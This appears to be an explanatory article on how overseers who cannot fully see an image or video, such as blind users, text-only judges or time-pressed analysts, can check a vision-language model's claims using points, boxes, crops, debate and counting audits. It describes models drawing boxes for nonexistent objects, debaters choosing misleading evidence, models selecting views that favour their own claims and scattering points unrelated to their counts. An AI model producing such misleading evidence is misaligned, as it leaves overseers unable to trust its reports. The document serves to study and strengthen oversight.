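# Checking perceptual claims that cannot be pinned to a region or a moment

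## Judging what a model saw without seeing it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A user might ask it how many crates are in a photograph, or whether a man in a recording fell before or after an alarm. The person or program that has to decide whether to believe the answer often cannot look at the input. A person may be blind or have only an afternoon to check a ten-hour recording, and a program may read only text. The overseer is the person or model that must accept or reject a claim about an input it cannot fully perceive.

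An overseer can check some claims by asking the model to point to what it saw. If the model claims that there is a fire extinguisher by the door, it can give the exact spot, and the overseer only has to look there. Many claims can't be checked at a single place or moment. A count depends on every item in view and on there being no others, a mood belongs to the whole picture, and a total over ten hours depends on all ten hours. Pointing still helps if the overseer can break such a claim into parts that do have a place, but the overseer usually has to take some of the claim on trust.

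### Overseers who cannot look

Blind users of image-description apps face this problem daily. Such an app passes a photograph to a VLM, reads out the description and takes follow-up questions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people as they used one of these apps for two weeks, and collected 551 diary entries. The initial descriptions had a mean accuracy of 2.9 out of 3, but 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were wrong. With 626 questions asked, that is roughly 140 wrong answers, or about seven per person over the two weeks. Among responses to questions about text or graphics, 34.6% contained at least one invented detail.

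The participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. The app made errors such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg on a medicine label or giving the wrong cooking time, and a fluent sentence gives no sign that a number in it is wrong. The app ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so errors are probably rarer today, but they are no easier to notice.

A heatmap or a box drawn over a photograph does not help a blind person check what a model saw, because it is also visual. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind makers, counts inaccessible explanations of this kind among the things that make AI output harder for blind people to verify. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), which tested whether several differing descriptions make users warier than one,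 lists blind people's common workarounds: running the photo through more than one app, retaking it from another angle, using touch or another sense, and asking a sighted person. All of these take time, and touch does not work for a picture on a screen.

Sometimes the overseer is itself a model. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had a text-only language model rule on disagreements between two vision-language models. Sometimes the overseer can see but has too much footage to watch in full, like a safety analyst who can check any minute of a ten-hour warehouse video.

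### What a model can point with

A grounding output is a location that a model gives for its evidence. The simplest is a point, a pair of coordinates that shows where in the image the model places an object but not the object's size or edges. A box uses four numbers, for its left, top, right and bottom edges, to show the object's rough extent. Most objects are not rectangles, so a box usually includes some background and perhaps part of a neighbouring object. A mask is the full set of pixels that the model assigns to the object. It shows the outline and, where two objects overlap, which pixels the model assigns to each. For video and sound, a timestamp gives either a moment or a start and an end. It shows when an event happens in the recording but not where in the frame.

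All of these give the location of evidence in the input, whereas a crop (or, in video, a clip) is a piece of the input and so contains the evidence. It also removes the surroundings, so a crop of a crate shows that there is a crate but not what stands beside it. A careful overseer cuts the crop from the original file at the coordinates the model gave, because a picture supplied by the model could in principle have come from anywhere.

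Benchmarks usually score a box by its intersection over union with a box that a human approved, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The common threshold for a pass is 0.5, which is fairly generous. A box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass. In a row of crates, that box could include a good part of the next crate.

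### A box is only an address

A well-formed box does not show that the object is in the image. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 201 items, out of 1,005, whose descriptions contain a deliberate error and match nothing in the image, so the right response is to give no box. With reasoning modes switched off, most of the 25 models tested got none of the 201 right, including Qwen3-VL-235B, the strongest model on the benchmark overall. The highest score on these items was 7.0%.

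In one of their cases, the description was of a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the picture showed a light-haired child in a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. In one run with reasoning switched on, the Qwen model's reasoning included both mismatches and the possibility that the description was wrong, but the model still returned the box [592, 307, 697, 542]. A reader given only those coordinates could not tell that the shorts were blue.

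Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, trace the habit to training. The usual training examples describe only objects that exist, so a model is occasionally rewarded for a random box but never for answering "none". On FineCops-Ref, another benchmark of false descriptions, they found that the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused correctly 5.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B 51.6%. What appears to be the same Qwen3-VL-235B model scored zero on *GroundingME*, so the refusal rate evidently depends heavily on how the prompts are worded and how the errors are hidden. An overseer should not assume that either rate applies to its own footage.

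Training can make a model refuse false descriptions more often, but it can also make the model worse at locating real objects. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train the smaller model on a mix of true and false descriptions, correct refusals rose to 95.4%, but correct boxes for real objects fell from 73.6% to 30.1%. Their own method kept correct boxes at 69.6% and reached 61.1% on refusals, so the model still drew a box for about four in ten false descriptions.

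A model can also draw a box around the right thing but describe it wrongly. *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark on which models must locate and explain the errors in a caption, includes cases where the box is plausible but the explanation is partly incorrect. Anyone checking a box therefore has to compare its contents with the whole claim, including details such as the colour of a child's shorts, and not just confirm that it shows a child.

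### Three levels of access

How much an overseer can do with a grounding output depends on what it is able to open.

At the lowest level, the judge has only text. It can still do arithmetic on coordinates and look for contradictions. A box whose right edge lies at 1,950 in an image 1,920 pixels wide is a mistake, and so is a report that puts a phone call after a departure but times the call at 14:05 and the departure at 14:20. These checks take little effort and are worth running first, but they catch only reports that contradict themselves or known facts about the file, so a consistent invention passes. Asking for an explanation may not help either, because explanations can mislead people who cannot see the image, which is the problem *Believing without Seeing* (2025) addresses.

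Some evidence on how much an overseer loses at this level comes from work on text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked language-model judges to find errors in machine-written text, either with the source that the text had to respect or without it (blind). On one corpus the best blind judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with the source reached 0.775. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, so paying for a better blind judge did not close the gap. When a system revised its answers to suit a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of instructions it met fell from 84% to 70%, while simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 advance predictions they tested met their bar, so the exact figures deserve some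 caution. The main result is hardly surprising, though, since a judge cannot catch a contradiction with something it has never been shown.

At the next level, the overseer can open a few of many crops or clips. It can now find the blue shorts, but it can't check the views it leaves unopened, so the result depends heavily on which ones it opens. In the text experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the errors that a judge could find with the full source. That is encouraging, but relevant sentences in an article tend to share words with the claim, and an overseer has no such guide to which corner of a warehouse matters. If the model that made the claim also picks the views, it may pick the ones that favor its claim, whether or not it intends to deceive.

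The last level is a delegated checker, a person or another model who can see the input and reports back. The visual-interpreting company Aira offers this as a service. According to Aira's *In case you missed it free Access AI open to all Explorers*, a blind user can send an AI's answer about a photo to a human interpreter, who sees the conversation and judges whether the answer is accurate. A user writing in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* reported getting either an "OK" or a corrected description in around 30 seconds. The overseer has to trust the checker, who may be careless or hurried, and usually cannot check the checker's work. Delegation also scales badly, since a person can check a photo of a pill bottle in thirty seconds but not ten hours of footage.

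### Six pixels: the MNIST debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the first experiment in which a judge relied on pointing instead of seeing the whole image. The paper proposes supervising AI systems stronger than their judges by having two of them debate, each exposing the other's mistakes. In the experiment, the debaters saw a complete image from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and the judge did not.

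Two players see the whole digit. One names it truthfully and the other names a wrong digit, then they take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time to the judge, up to a total of four or six. The judge is a small neural network that the researchers trained beforehand to recognise digits from random scatterings of inked pixels. It scores the two named digits using the revealed pixels, and the higher score wins. The players are search algorithms that run 10,000 trial playouts per move. The rules favour the liar, which plays a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and wins the image if it wins any of those games.

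The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four. After a debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Much of this improvement came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

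The liar could choose its pixels to mislead but could not forge them, and Irving and colleagues treat that as a condition of the scheme. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The lies that succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, probably because the rules allowed only inked pixels. An honest player could not show blank paper where an 8 would have a stroke. Many claims depend on something being missing, which is hard to show by pointing.

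The researchers also built a version for people, in which two debaters talk to a judge about a photo of a cat or a dog. The debaters can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each can reveal one real pixel. A rectangle is only a claim about the photo, and a revealed pixel is the only evidence that could settle it. In informal play, the researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal trials for later.

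The judge in that experiment was a tiny classifier, and random pixels were a weak baseline, since almost any sensible choice of pixels should do better. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an undated forum post, describes a later rerun that compared debate with a single adviser who names the class and picks all the evidence. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, the adviser learned to exploit its quirks, and debate at full strength chose the right class more often by 4.8 to 22.9 points. The advantage disappeared once the judge had trained on the evidence that the players select and could see which class they claimed. On MNIST, the adviser then scored 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. These are toy images, but the results suggest that an overseer who opens a few views gains more from knowing how someone picked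 them than from having a second model pick half.

### The warehouse report

In this invented case, a fixed camera with a microphone covers one end of a warehouse. A worker falls during a ten-hour recording, and the site's safety analyst gives the file to a VLM and asks for a report, with grounding outputs wherever the model can supply them. The model returns ten claims.

| Claim in the report | What the model attached |
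|---|---|
| There are 45 crates | 45 points on one frame |
| The forklift is left of the rack | A box for each |
| A worker stands 10 metres away | A box around the worker |
| The alarm preceded the fall and caused it | Two timestamps |
| The forklift made about 111 passes in ten hours | A few sample timestamps |
| A stack is unsafe | A step-by-step argument with a box at each step |
| The place is a loading dock | A list of cues, some with boxes |
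| The footage is authentic | Nothing |
| A worker looks stressed | A crop of the worker |
| A man meant to steal | A start and an end time |

The analyst has every level of access, but the checks take different amounts of time. She can confirm in seconds that the list of points has 45 entries and that the alarm's timestamp comes first. Opening a crop around each of the 45 points takes five seconds per point, or just under four minutes in total. Watching the whole recording would take her or a colleague ten hours. She has nothing to open for the claim that the footage is authentic, and it is not obvious what the model could have attached.

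## Sorting claims: pointable, unlocalizable or underdetermined

The safety analyst could start opening crops straight away, but for some of the ten claims she would be wasting her time. The clip of the man who supposedly meant to steal shows what he did, and she could watch it all week without learning why he did it. It makes sense to sort the claims before checking any of them, according to the kind of evidence that could settle each one. Three questions do most of the sorting:

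1. Would a careful observer with the whole input and unlimited time know the answer? If not, the claim is underdetermined.
2. If so, does the claim have a small certificate, meaning a few parts of the input that prove it once someone has checked them? If it does, the claim is pointable.
3. If it does not, does the claim split into pointable parts plus a rule for combining them, and can the overseer check the rule?

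A claim that reaches the last question is unlocalizable, meaning it can be settled from the input, but only by considering all or much of the input together. If the claim can be split and the rule holds up, the overseer can still check most of it part by part. Otherwise, she needs corroboration from another model, sensor or record whose errors are at least partly independent, or she has to accept the claim on the model's track record.

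Counting a forklift's passes over ten hours is tedious, but a patient person with unlimited time would get the answer, so a claim about the number of passes is not underdetermined.

An overseer who cannot see the input can often tell whether a claim is underdetermined by trying to describe two situations that would have produced the same recording, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. For example, a man carrying a box to his car would look the same on video whether he was stealing it or his manager had asked him to move it. The wording of a claim is not always enough for this test. Someone has to look at the picture, for instance, to tell whether it is sharp enough to read the number on a crate.

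### Certificate size

In a simplified model, a grid divides a frame into *n* cells, each either empty or holding one crate. Real crates straddle cells and block each other from view, but the simplification makes the arithmetic exact. The certificate size of a true claim is the smallest number of cells an overseer must open to prove it.

To prove "at least *k* crates", she only has to open *k* cells that hold crates. To prove "exactly *k* crates", she has to open all *n* cells, because any closed cell might or might not hold a crate, and only one of those possibilities gives a total of *k*. To prove "at most *k*", she has to open *n* − *k* empty cells, and to prove "no crates", she has to open all *n*.

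On a grid of 40 by 25 cells, verifying "at least 45 crates" therefore means checking 45 cells, while verifying "exactly 45" means checking all 1,000. At five seconds a cell, the exact count would take about 83 minutes. A sighted person can look over the whole frame at once, but a blind overseer can't, and neither can a program that may open only a limited number of crops.

Disproving an exact count can take much less work than confirming it. If the model counts 45 crates and there are really 46, then 46 cells are enough to show the error. The model has already supplied 45 of them, so most of the work is finding the one it left out.

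How a claim is sorted depends on the overseer's time and resources as well as on the claim itself, because no fixed number makes a certificate small. An analyst with an afternoon can open 45 crops, but a blind person who has to send each one to an interpreter probably won't. Still, almost any overseer would find two boxes few and ten hours of video a lot.

### Small tests, long paths

Only some properties of a whole picture reduce to small tests. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, worked out which geometric properties do. They studied the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that runs many small tests on an image, weights the results, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. They developed the work into a book, *Perceptrons* (1969).

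A figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, if the midpoint between any two of its points also lies inside it. Convexity is therefore a conjunction of three-point tests, which means that every test has to pass. An overseer can show that an oil spill is not convex by finding one pair of points whose midpoint lies outside it. To prove that the spill is convex, she would have to check every pair, and a spill of 100 cells has 4,950 pairs.

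By contrast, no conjunction of tests of bounded size can recognise connectedness. Minsky and Papert call a figure connected if a path through adjacent squares joins any two of its points. In a grid of three rows, a figure that fills the top and bottom rows and leaves the middle row empty is in two pieces. If the rows are longer than *k* cells, a test that examines only *k* cells misses at least one cell in the middle row. Filling that cell joins the two pieces without changing anything the test examines, so a test that rejects the disconnected figure would also reject a connected one.

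Minsky and Papert proved a stronger theorem, which covers any weighted sum of small tests and not just conjunctions. Their proof uses 2*m* + 1 rows of 4*m*² squares each, with every odd row filled. The figure is connected only if each even row has at least one filled square, and they showed that recognising this takes tests of at least *m* squares. Since *m* can be arbitrarily large, no fixed test size is enough for all grids.

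Their measure, the order of a property, is the size of the largest test needed, which is different from certificate size. "Exactly 45 crates" has order 2. If each filled cell has a weight of 89 and each pair of filled cells has a weight of −2, then *N* filled cells give a total of 90*N* − *N*², which reaches 2,025 only when *N* is 45. Each test covers one or two cells, but the machine has to run the tests over the entire grid. For an overseer with a limited number of crops, what matters is how many cells she has to check in total, and confirming the exact count still requires all *n*.

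A guarantee about the input can make a property detectable when it otherwise wouldn't be. Doroudi's *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* points to a less familiar result from the book, that perceptrons can detect connectedness if an image is guaranteed to have no holes. An overseer may have similar guarantees, such as a site rule that nobody stacks crates two deep. She then has to check that the guarantee holds, but that may be easier than checking the claim.

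Even without one, a model can still show that two places are connected. If the report had claimed that a clear route runs from the dock door to the fire exit, the model could list the floor cells along the route in order. Even a text-only overseer could confirm from the coordinates that the list starts at the door, ends at the exit and skips no cells. Someone who can open crops would then check that each cell is clear, which takes five minutes for a route of 60 cells. Finding a route through a cluttered floor may be hard, but the overseer only has to check the one listed.

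One blocked cell ruins the route, so the analyst can't spot-check a path as she might a set of examples. If one of the 60 cells is blocked and she opens ten at random, she has only a one-in-six chance of finding it. A claim that there is no clear route also has a long certificate, an unbroken line of obstacles between the door and the exit. Verifying that all the oil on the floor is one puddle takes more than a path, because a separate puddle could lie in any unopened cell.

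### The rule that joins the parts

The rule for a count is to add up the crates, which is trivial, and to search the rest of the frame to confirm that none were missed.

Other rules come from outside the input. The claim that a stack is unsafe might split into a lean, an overhanging crate and a missing strap, and the model can draw a box for each. Whether those defects make the stack unsafe depends on a standard, which the analyst can look up if the site has a written one. If the model used an unstated standard instead, she could confirm every box and still have little reason to accept the conclusion.

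For some claims, nobody can state the rule for combining the cues. Most people can recognise a loading dock, but few could say how many cues are enough or how much a roller door counts against a missing ramp. The overseer can check the cues but not how the model weighed them. The worst case is a whole-signal claim, which has no separate parts to check because it rests on statistics of the entire image, sound or video. Claims about style or synthetic origin may be of this kind.

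### Hard to see, or not there to see

Unlocalizable and underdetermined claims can look alike in a report because the model has no short, convincing evidence to attach to either. "There are 45 crates in view" is unlocalizable because it takes the whole frame to settle it. "There are 45 crates in the warehouse" is underdetermined because the camera covers only one end of the building. Similarly, "the forklift passed the camera about 111 times" takes ten hours to verify, while "the forklift made about 111 trips that day" also depends on where the forklift went off camera.

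Mistakes about the first claim in each pair are errors of observation, such as when the model skips a crate or drowsy colleagues miss a pass at the seventh hour. Separate observations tend to go wrong in different places, so checking more crops, watching more slowly or using a second model will usually help.

None of that helps with an underdetermined claim, because everyone who looks at the recording lacks the same fact. Five models might agree that a worker stands 10 metres away, perhaps because they all assume racks of a typical size. Their agreement would only show that they guess alike, even though it would look like strong evidence. The analyst needs outside information, such as a floor plan, a stock list or footage from a camera at the other end. Another crop from the same camera doesn't count. If she can't get outside information, she can accept a narrower claim, for example that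 the worker stands next to the second rack.

An underdetermined claim may still be true. The man may have meant to steal, and a model may guess such intentions correctly more often than not. But the overseer could not confirm the guess from this recording, however closely they checked it, and would have to rely on the model's track record.

### What disagreement between people shows

No observer has unlimited time, but we can ask several people and see whether they agree. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used disagreement between annotators in 2023 to find ambiguous questions about images. In VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, ten annotators vote on whether each photograph can answer its question. When He and Chen (2026) drew unanswerable examples from it for *From Knowing to Abstaining*, they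 required at least seven of the ten votes. They found 1,310 usable examples with nine or ten votes and took another 393 from those with seven or eight, so people evidently disagree even about whether a photograph is good enough to answer from.

People may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the input, such as carelessness or different conventions. If each of ten people slips one time in ten, independently of the others, at least one will dissent about 65% of the time on a question with a clear answer, which is a good reason not to demand unanimity. Conventions differ when, for example, one person counts a crate that is half out of frame and another doesn't, so they report 45 and 44 after seeing the same thing.

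A second round can separate these. If the annotators look again with more time, most careless answers should disappear. If the overseer then writes down what counts as a crate, differences of convention should disappear too. Disagreement that remains after both steps is fairly good evidence that the input doesn't determine the answer, although it could also mean that the task needs expertise the annotators lack.

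Agreement among viewers is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten people who watch a man hurry out with a box may all call him a thief because they share an assumption, even though the footage fits an errand equally well. The overseer should try to describe two situations that fit the footage, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, even after a unanimous vote.

### Claims with more than one meaning

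Sometimes a claim is ambiguous, and the analyst can't sort it until she knows which reading is intended. "A worker stands 10 metres away" could refer to any of several workers, and the distance could be from the camera, the forklift or the door. She can resolve this by asking the model to clarify, which takes less work than gathering new evidence about the warehouse.

Ideally, a model would point out the problem itself. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous visual questions, matches the response to the degree of ambiguity. The model should simply answer if the context makes the meaning obvious, answer for each reading if there are a few reasonable ones, and ask for clarification only if the question is seriously unclear. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* that the usual training teaches models to answer rather than ask.

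Riedler and colleagues tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters on questions such as what "the man" is holding in a picture of several men. By default, the models almost never asked for clarification. When instructed to ask if the meaning was unclear, Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 44% of the ambiguous questions. When the researchers also adjusted the model's internal activations as it wrote, the figure rose to 92%, but the models then asked needless questions about clear cases. Adding a classifier that first predicted whether a question was ambiguous raised the share of inputs the models handled properly from 59.0% to 77.0% on average.

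An analyst can tell the model to list its readings before it writes the report, or go through the finished report herself and ask "which one?" and "from where?". She can't adjust the model's activations when all she has is a finished report.

### Asking the model whether it can know

An overseer might ask the model whether its input is enough to answer a question, since the model has that input, but the result depends heavily on how the overseer asks. He and Chen built a test of 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. When simply asked the questions, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models on 16.3%. When the models were asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?", the open models flagged 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 94.9%.

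Probes of two small models suggest that their internal states carried information about whether a question was answerable, though their answers rarely reflected it. A simple calculation on those states, taken while the models were answering normally, separated answerable from unanswerable questions quite well. He and Chen suspect that training rewards giving an answer, which is consistent with models drawing boxes around objects that are not there. The models did worst on counting, where every untreated model, when asked directly, abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable questions.

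The explicit question also produces false alarms. The closed models accepted only 68.4% of the questions that did have answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted just 38.4%. If one claim in ten in a report were underdetermined, then at the closed models' average rates about three in four flagged claims would be ones the input does settle, while fewer than 1% of the claims that pass would be underdetermined. The analyst could therefore trust a "yes, a viewer could tell" much more than a "no".

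These rates may not carry over to warehouse footage, and the closed models tested were all among their makers' cheaper ones. Qwen3.6-27B helped select the unanswerable questions and was then tested on them, so its score of 96.7% is probably inflated. A human check of 100 questions confirmed 93 of the labels.

He and Chen found that on MM-UPD, an earlier benchmark, a classifier that saw only the text could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 90.17% of the time, so a model could do well there without looking at the image. They filtered their own questions until the text no longer revealed which were answerable. In most of the remaining questions, the target was too small or blurred (52.38%) or hidden from view (44.28%), with some questions in both groups. Only 1.73% needed outside knowledge. The filtering probably lowered that last figure, because a question about someone's motives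 can be recognized as unanswerable from its wording. A text-only overseer can catch such questions herself, but she needs help when the target is too small, blurred or hidden.

A high rate of abstention proves little by itself. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that the model LLaVA correctly rejected 96.7% of unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost all the ordinary ones unanswerable. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a stricter score, dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a solvable question and also abstains on its unsolvable twin. Similarly, the analyst might ask the model whether a viewer could tell that there is a rack in the frame, and whether a viewer could tell what is inside a sealed crate. If the model gives the same verdict on both, she should ignore its other verdicts.

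### The ten claims, sorted

The claim about the alarm has two parts that belong in different groups, so it takes up two rows.

| Claim in the report | Group | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| There are 45 crates | Unlocalizable, but splits | A crop for each crate in view, plus a search of the rest of the frame |
| The forklift is left of the rack | Pointable | Two boxes, once she knows whose left the model means |
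| A worker stands 10 metres away | Underdetermined without a known scale | A floor plan, or a narrower claim about what the worker stands next to |
| The alarm preceded the fall | Pointable | A short clip of each |
| The alarm caused the fall | Underdetermined | The worker's own account, or a narrower claim about the delay between them |
| The forklift made about 111 passes in ten hours | Unlocalizable, but splits | A clip for each pass, plus the footage in between |
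| A stack is unsafe | Unlocalizable, but splits | A box for each defect, plus a written standard; underdetermined if the standard depends on hidden weights |
| The place is a loading dock | Unlocalizable, splits only in part | Boxes for the cues, but no agreed rule for weighing them |
| The footage is authentic | Unlocalizable if a forgery would leave traces, otherwise underdetermined | Tests on the whole file, or records of where it came from |
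| A worker looks stressed | Unlocalizable | Face, posture and setting together; whether the worker *is* stressed is underdetermined |
| A man meant to steal | Underdetermined | Outside evidence of his reasons, or a narrower claim about what he carried and when |

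## Checking a count by its points

The report puts 45 crates in view and comes with 45 points. It is a weak sign that the numbers match, because a list can have the right length and still be wrong. It might leave two crates unmarked (omissions), mark a shadow (a phantom) and mark one crate twice (a duplicate), and the errors would cancel. An overseer who wants to rely on the count has to check the points themselves, in five steps:

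1. Ask for one point per item, at its centre. Say what counts as an item, for example whether a crate half out of frame does, and which scale the coordinates should use.
2. Count the points, and use that number instead of the total the model gives.
3. Measure the distances between points and open a crop wherever two are unusually close, in case they mark the same item.
4. Open the other points, or a random sample of them, to find phantoms.
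5. Open a sample of the unmarked areas to find omissions.

The coordinate scale is easy to overlook. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that used pixel positions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, so every mark landed in the wrong place. The model then gave the same wrong points four times. An overseer who opened crops at those positions might have concluded that the model had invented everything.

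For duplicates, "unusually close" could mean closer than half the typical distance between neighbouring points, roughly the cut-off Jia and colleagues use. Distance alone can't identify duplicates, because crates at the back look closer together and a long crate could have a point at each end. The crop has to be wide enough to show whether two points lie on the same crate.

The analyst opens a crop around each of the 45 points. Two points are duplicates and three are phantoms (two shadows and a gap in a stack), so 40 crates remain. If she had opened only ten points at random, she would have had a 46% chance of seeing none of the phantoms. Sampling makes more sense for long lists. If 30 randomly chosen points include no phantoms, probably fewer than one in ten of the whole list are phantoms, because a list with more phantoms would give a sample with none less than 5% of the time.

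### "At least", never "exactly"

The 40 confirmed points prove that there are at least 40 crates, but not that there are exactly 40, because any unopened cell of the grid in the previous section could hold another crate.

This makes omissions much harder to find than phantoms. The analyst has opened 43 of the grid's 1,000 cells, fewer than the number of points because each duplicate shares a cell with another point. If five of the remaining 957 cells hold a crate and she opens 100 at random, she will spend over eight minutes and more likely than not find none. If she finds one, her best estimate is that the model missed about ten, but the true figure could be from one to around fifty.

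Someone who can see the whole frame can check faster by drawing the points on it and looking for crates without one. Overseers who can't see the whole frame can first open the areas most likely to contain unmarked crates. Jia and colleagues found that models left whole regions of dense scenes unmarked, so an area without points beside a tight cluster of them is a good place to start.

### Counting the points instead of trusting the total

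The total that a model gives after listing its points can differ from the number of points, sometimes by a lot. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues studied this in *Getting to the Point* (2026) with a method they call point-then-count, in which a model writes down the coordinates of each object and then a total. They credit the approach to Deitke and colleagues, who in 2024 released the open Molmo models and the open data behind them, PixMo. A 2026 successor, Molmo2, adds video.

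Alghisi and colleagues trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on pictures of one to nine coloured shapes against a black background, then tested them on pictures of 10 to 18. They trained one version of each model to give only a number and another to point to the shapes first. The table gives the share of test pictures each version got right.

| Model | Trained to give only a number | Trained to point: stated total | Trained to point: number of points | Trained to point: every point right |
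|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% |

The smallest model usually found all the shapes but then gave the wrong total, plausibly because its training never included a total above nine. Counting its points would have given the right answer four times as often as using its stated total.

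A stated total that agrees with the points isn't a second observation of the picture either. When the researchers gave the trained models the correct coordinates but replaced the picture with a black image, accuracy barely changed, so the models were evidently getting their totals from the list. When the researchers deleted one coordinate from the list, accuracy fell by more than 80 percentage points, because the models did not go back to the picture to recover the missing shape.

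The points themselves were mostly good. Their F1 score, which drops both when points miss and when objects go unmarked, was above 94% for every model. But a list that skips one object out of 18 gives the wrong count and still has an F1 of 97%. The number of points can also be right even when some of the points are wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the number was right in 95% of pictures and the full list in 88%, so in some 6 or 7% of pictures, wrong points made up for missed objects in the count.

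Flat shapes on a black background are among the easiest things to count. The researchers also trained the models on photographs of 1 to 10 objects and tested them on photographs of 11 to 20. The number of points was correct only 16% to 34% of the time, but the stated totals were correct even less often (1% to 26%).

The gains also depend on training in pointing. Without it, asking a model to point usually makes its count worse. On the pictures of 10 to 18 shapes, untrained InternVL3.5 was right 47% of the time when it gave only a number, but the number of points it listed was right only 16% of the time. Even with one to nine shapes, three of the four untrained models did worse when they pointed first. The fourth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, stayed at 78% accuracy, but most of its coordinates lay outside the picture, an error that an overseer with only text could have noticed. Molmo 7B, which already had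 training in pointing, went from 53% to nearly 100%. It therefore helps to find out whether a model's makers trained it to produce points before asking for them.

### What goes wrong, mark by mark

Jia and colleagues tested nine models on 682 images, including computer-drawn dots, photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and PixMo-Count photographs of 2 to 10 objects. The model gives coordinates, and a simple program draws numbered tags there and returns the picture. The model can then add tags or answer. The program doesn't recognize objects, so the model alone determines where the tags go.

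For the dots and the larger photographs, the researchers had the true position of every object. They paired tags with objects one to one to keep the total distance small, and allowed no pair farther apart than half the median gap between neighbouring objects (or 15 pixels, if that was more). An unpaired tag within that distance of an object that already has a paired tag is a duplicate, and an unpaired tag farther than that from every object is a phantom. An object with no paired tag is an omission.

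The table shows the number of errors of each type per 100 real objects. The counting range is roughly the largest number of dots a model could count exactly at least 80% of the time, and comes from a separate test in which models gave only a number.

| Model | Counting range (dots) | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
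| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 45.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 |

Objects in real photographs are harder to count than dots. On photographs of 41 to 60 objects, a range that includes the crates, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 45% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 32.5%. None of the other seven models got above 10%. The models ran at low reasoning effort and might do better with more. Still, an overseer shouldn't expect a model to count 45 crates exactly just because it can count 150 dots.

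Phantoms were the most common problem overall, mainly because some models point imprecisely. Models that point well tended to miss objects in dense photographs. For every 100 objects there, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 and made about four duplicates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and made about two. An overseer can find duplicates with arithmetic and phantoms with a few crops, but has no easy way to find omissions.

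Errors can cancel in photographs too. When asked directly how many logs were in one photograph, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 32. After three rounds of tagging, it gave the correct answer, 46, but its tags included one duplicate and one phantom, and missed two logs.

Claude Sonnet 5 could count 20 dots but put a tag close enough to only 22 of every 100 objects. A model can evidently count fairly well without being able to point accurately to the objects, so bad points don't prove that a count is wrong. Some of its phantoms were probably near misses, since they fell from 55 to 34 per 100 objects when the researchers allowed 50% more distance between a tag and an object. An overseer who opens very tight crops might likewise reject points that land just beside a real crate.

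### Secretly removing a tag

A model could estimate a number first and then scatter that many points over the picture. The points would look like evidence but would have played no part in the count. To test for this, after a model's first round of tagging, Jia and colleagues secretly deleted one correct tag, renumbered the rest and returned the picture to the model.

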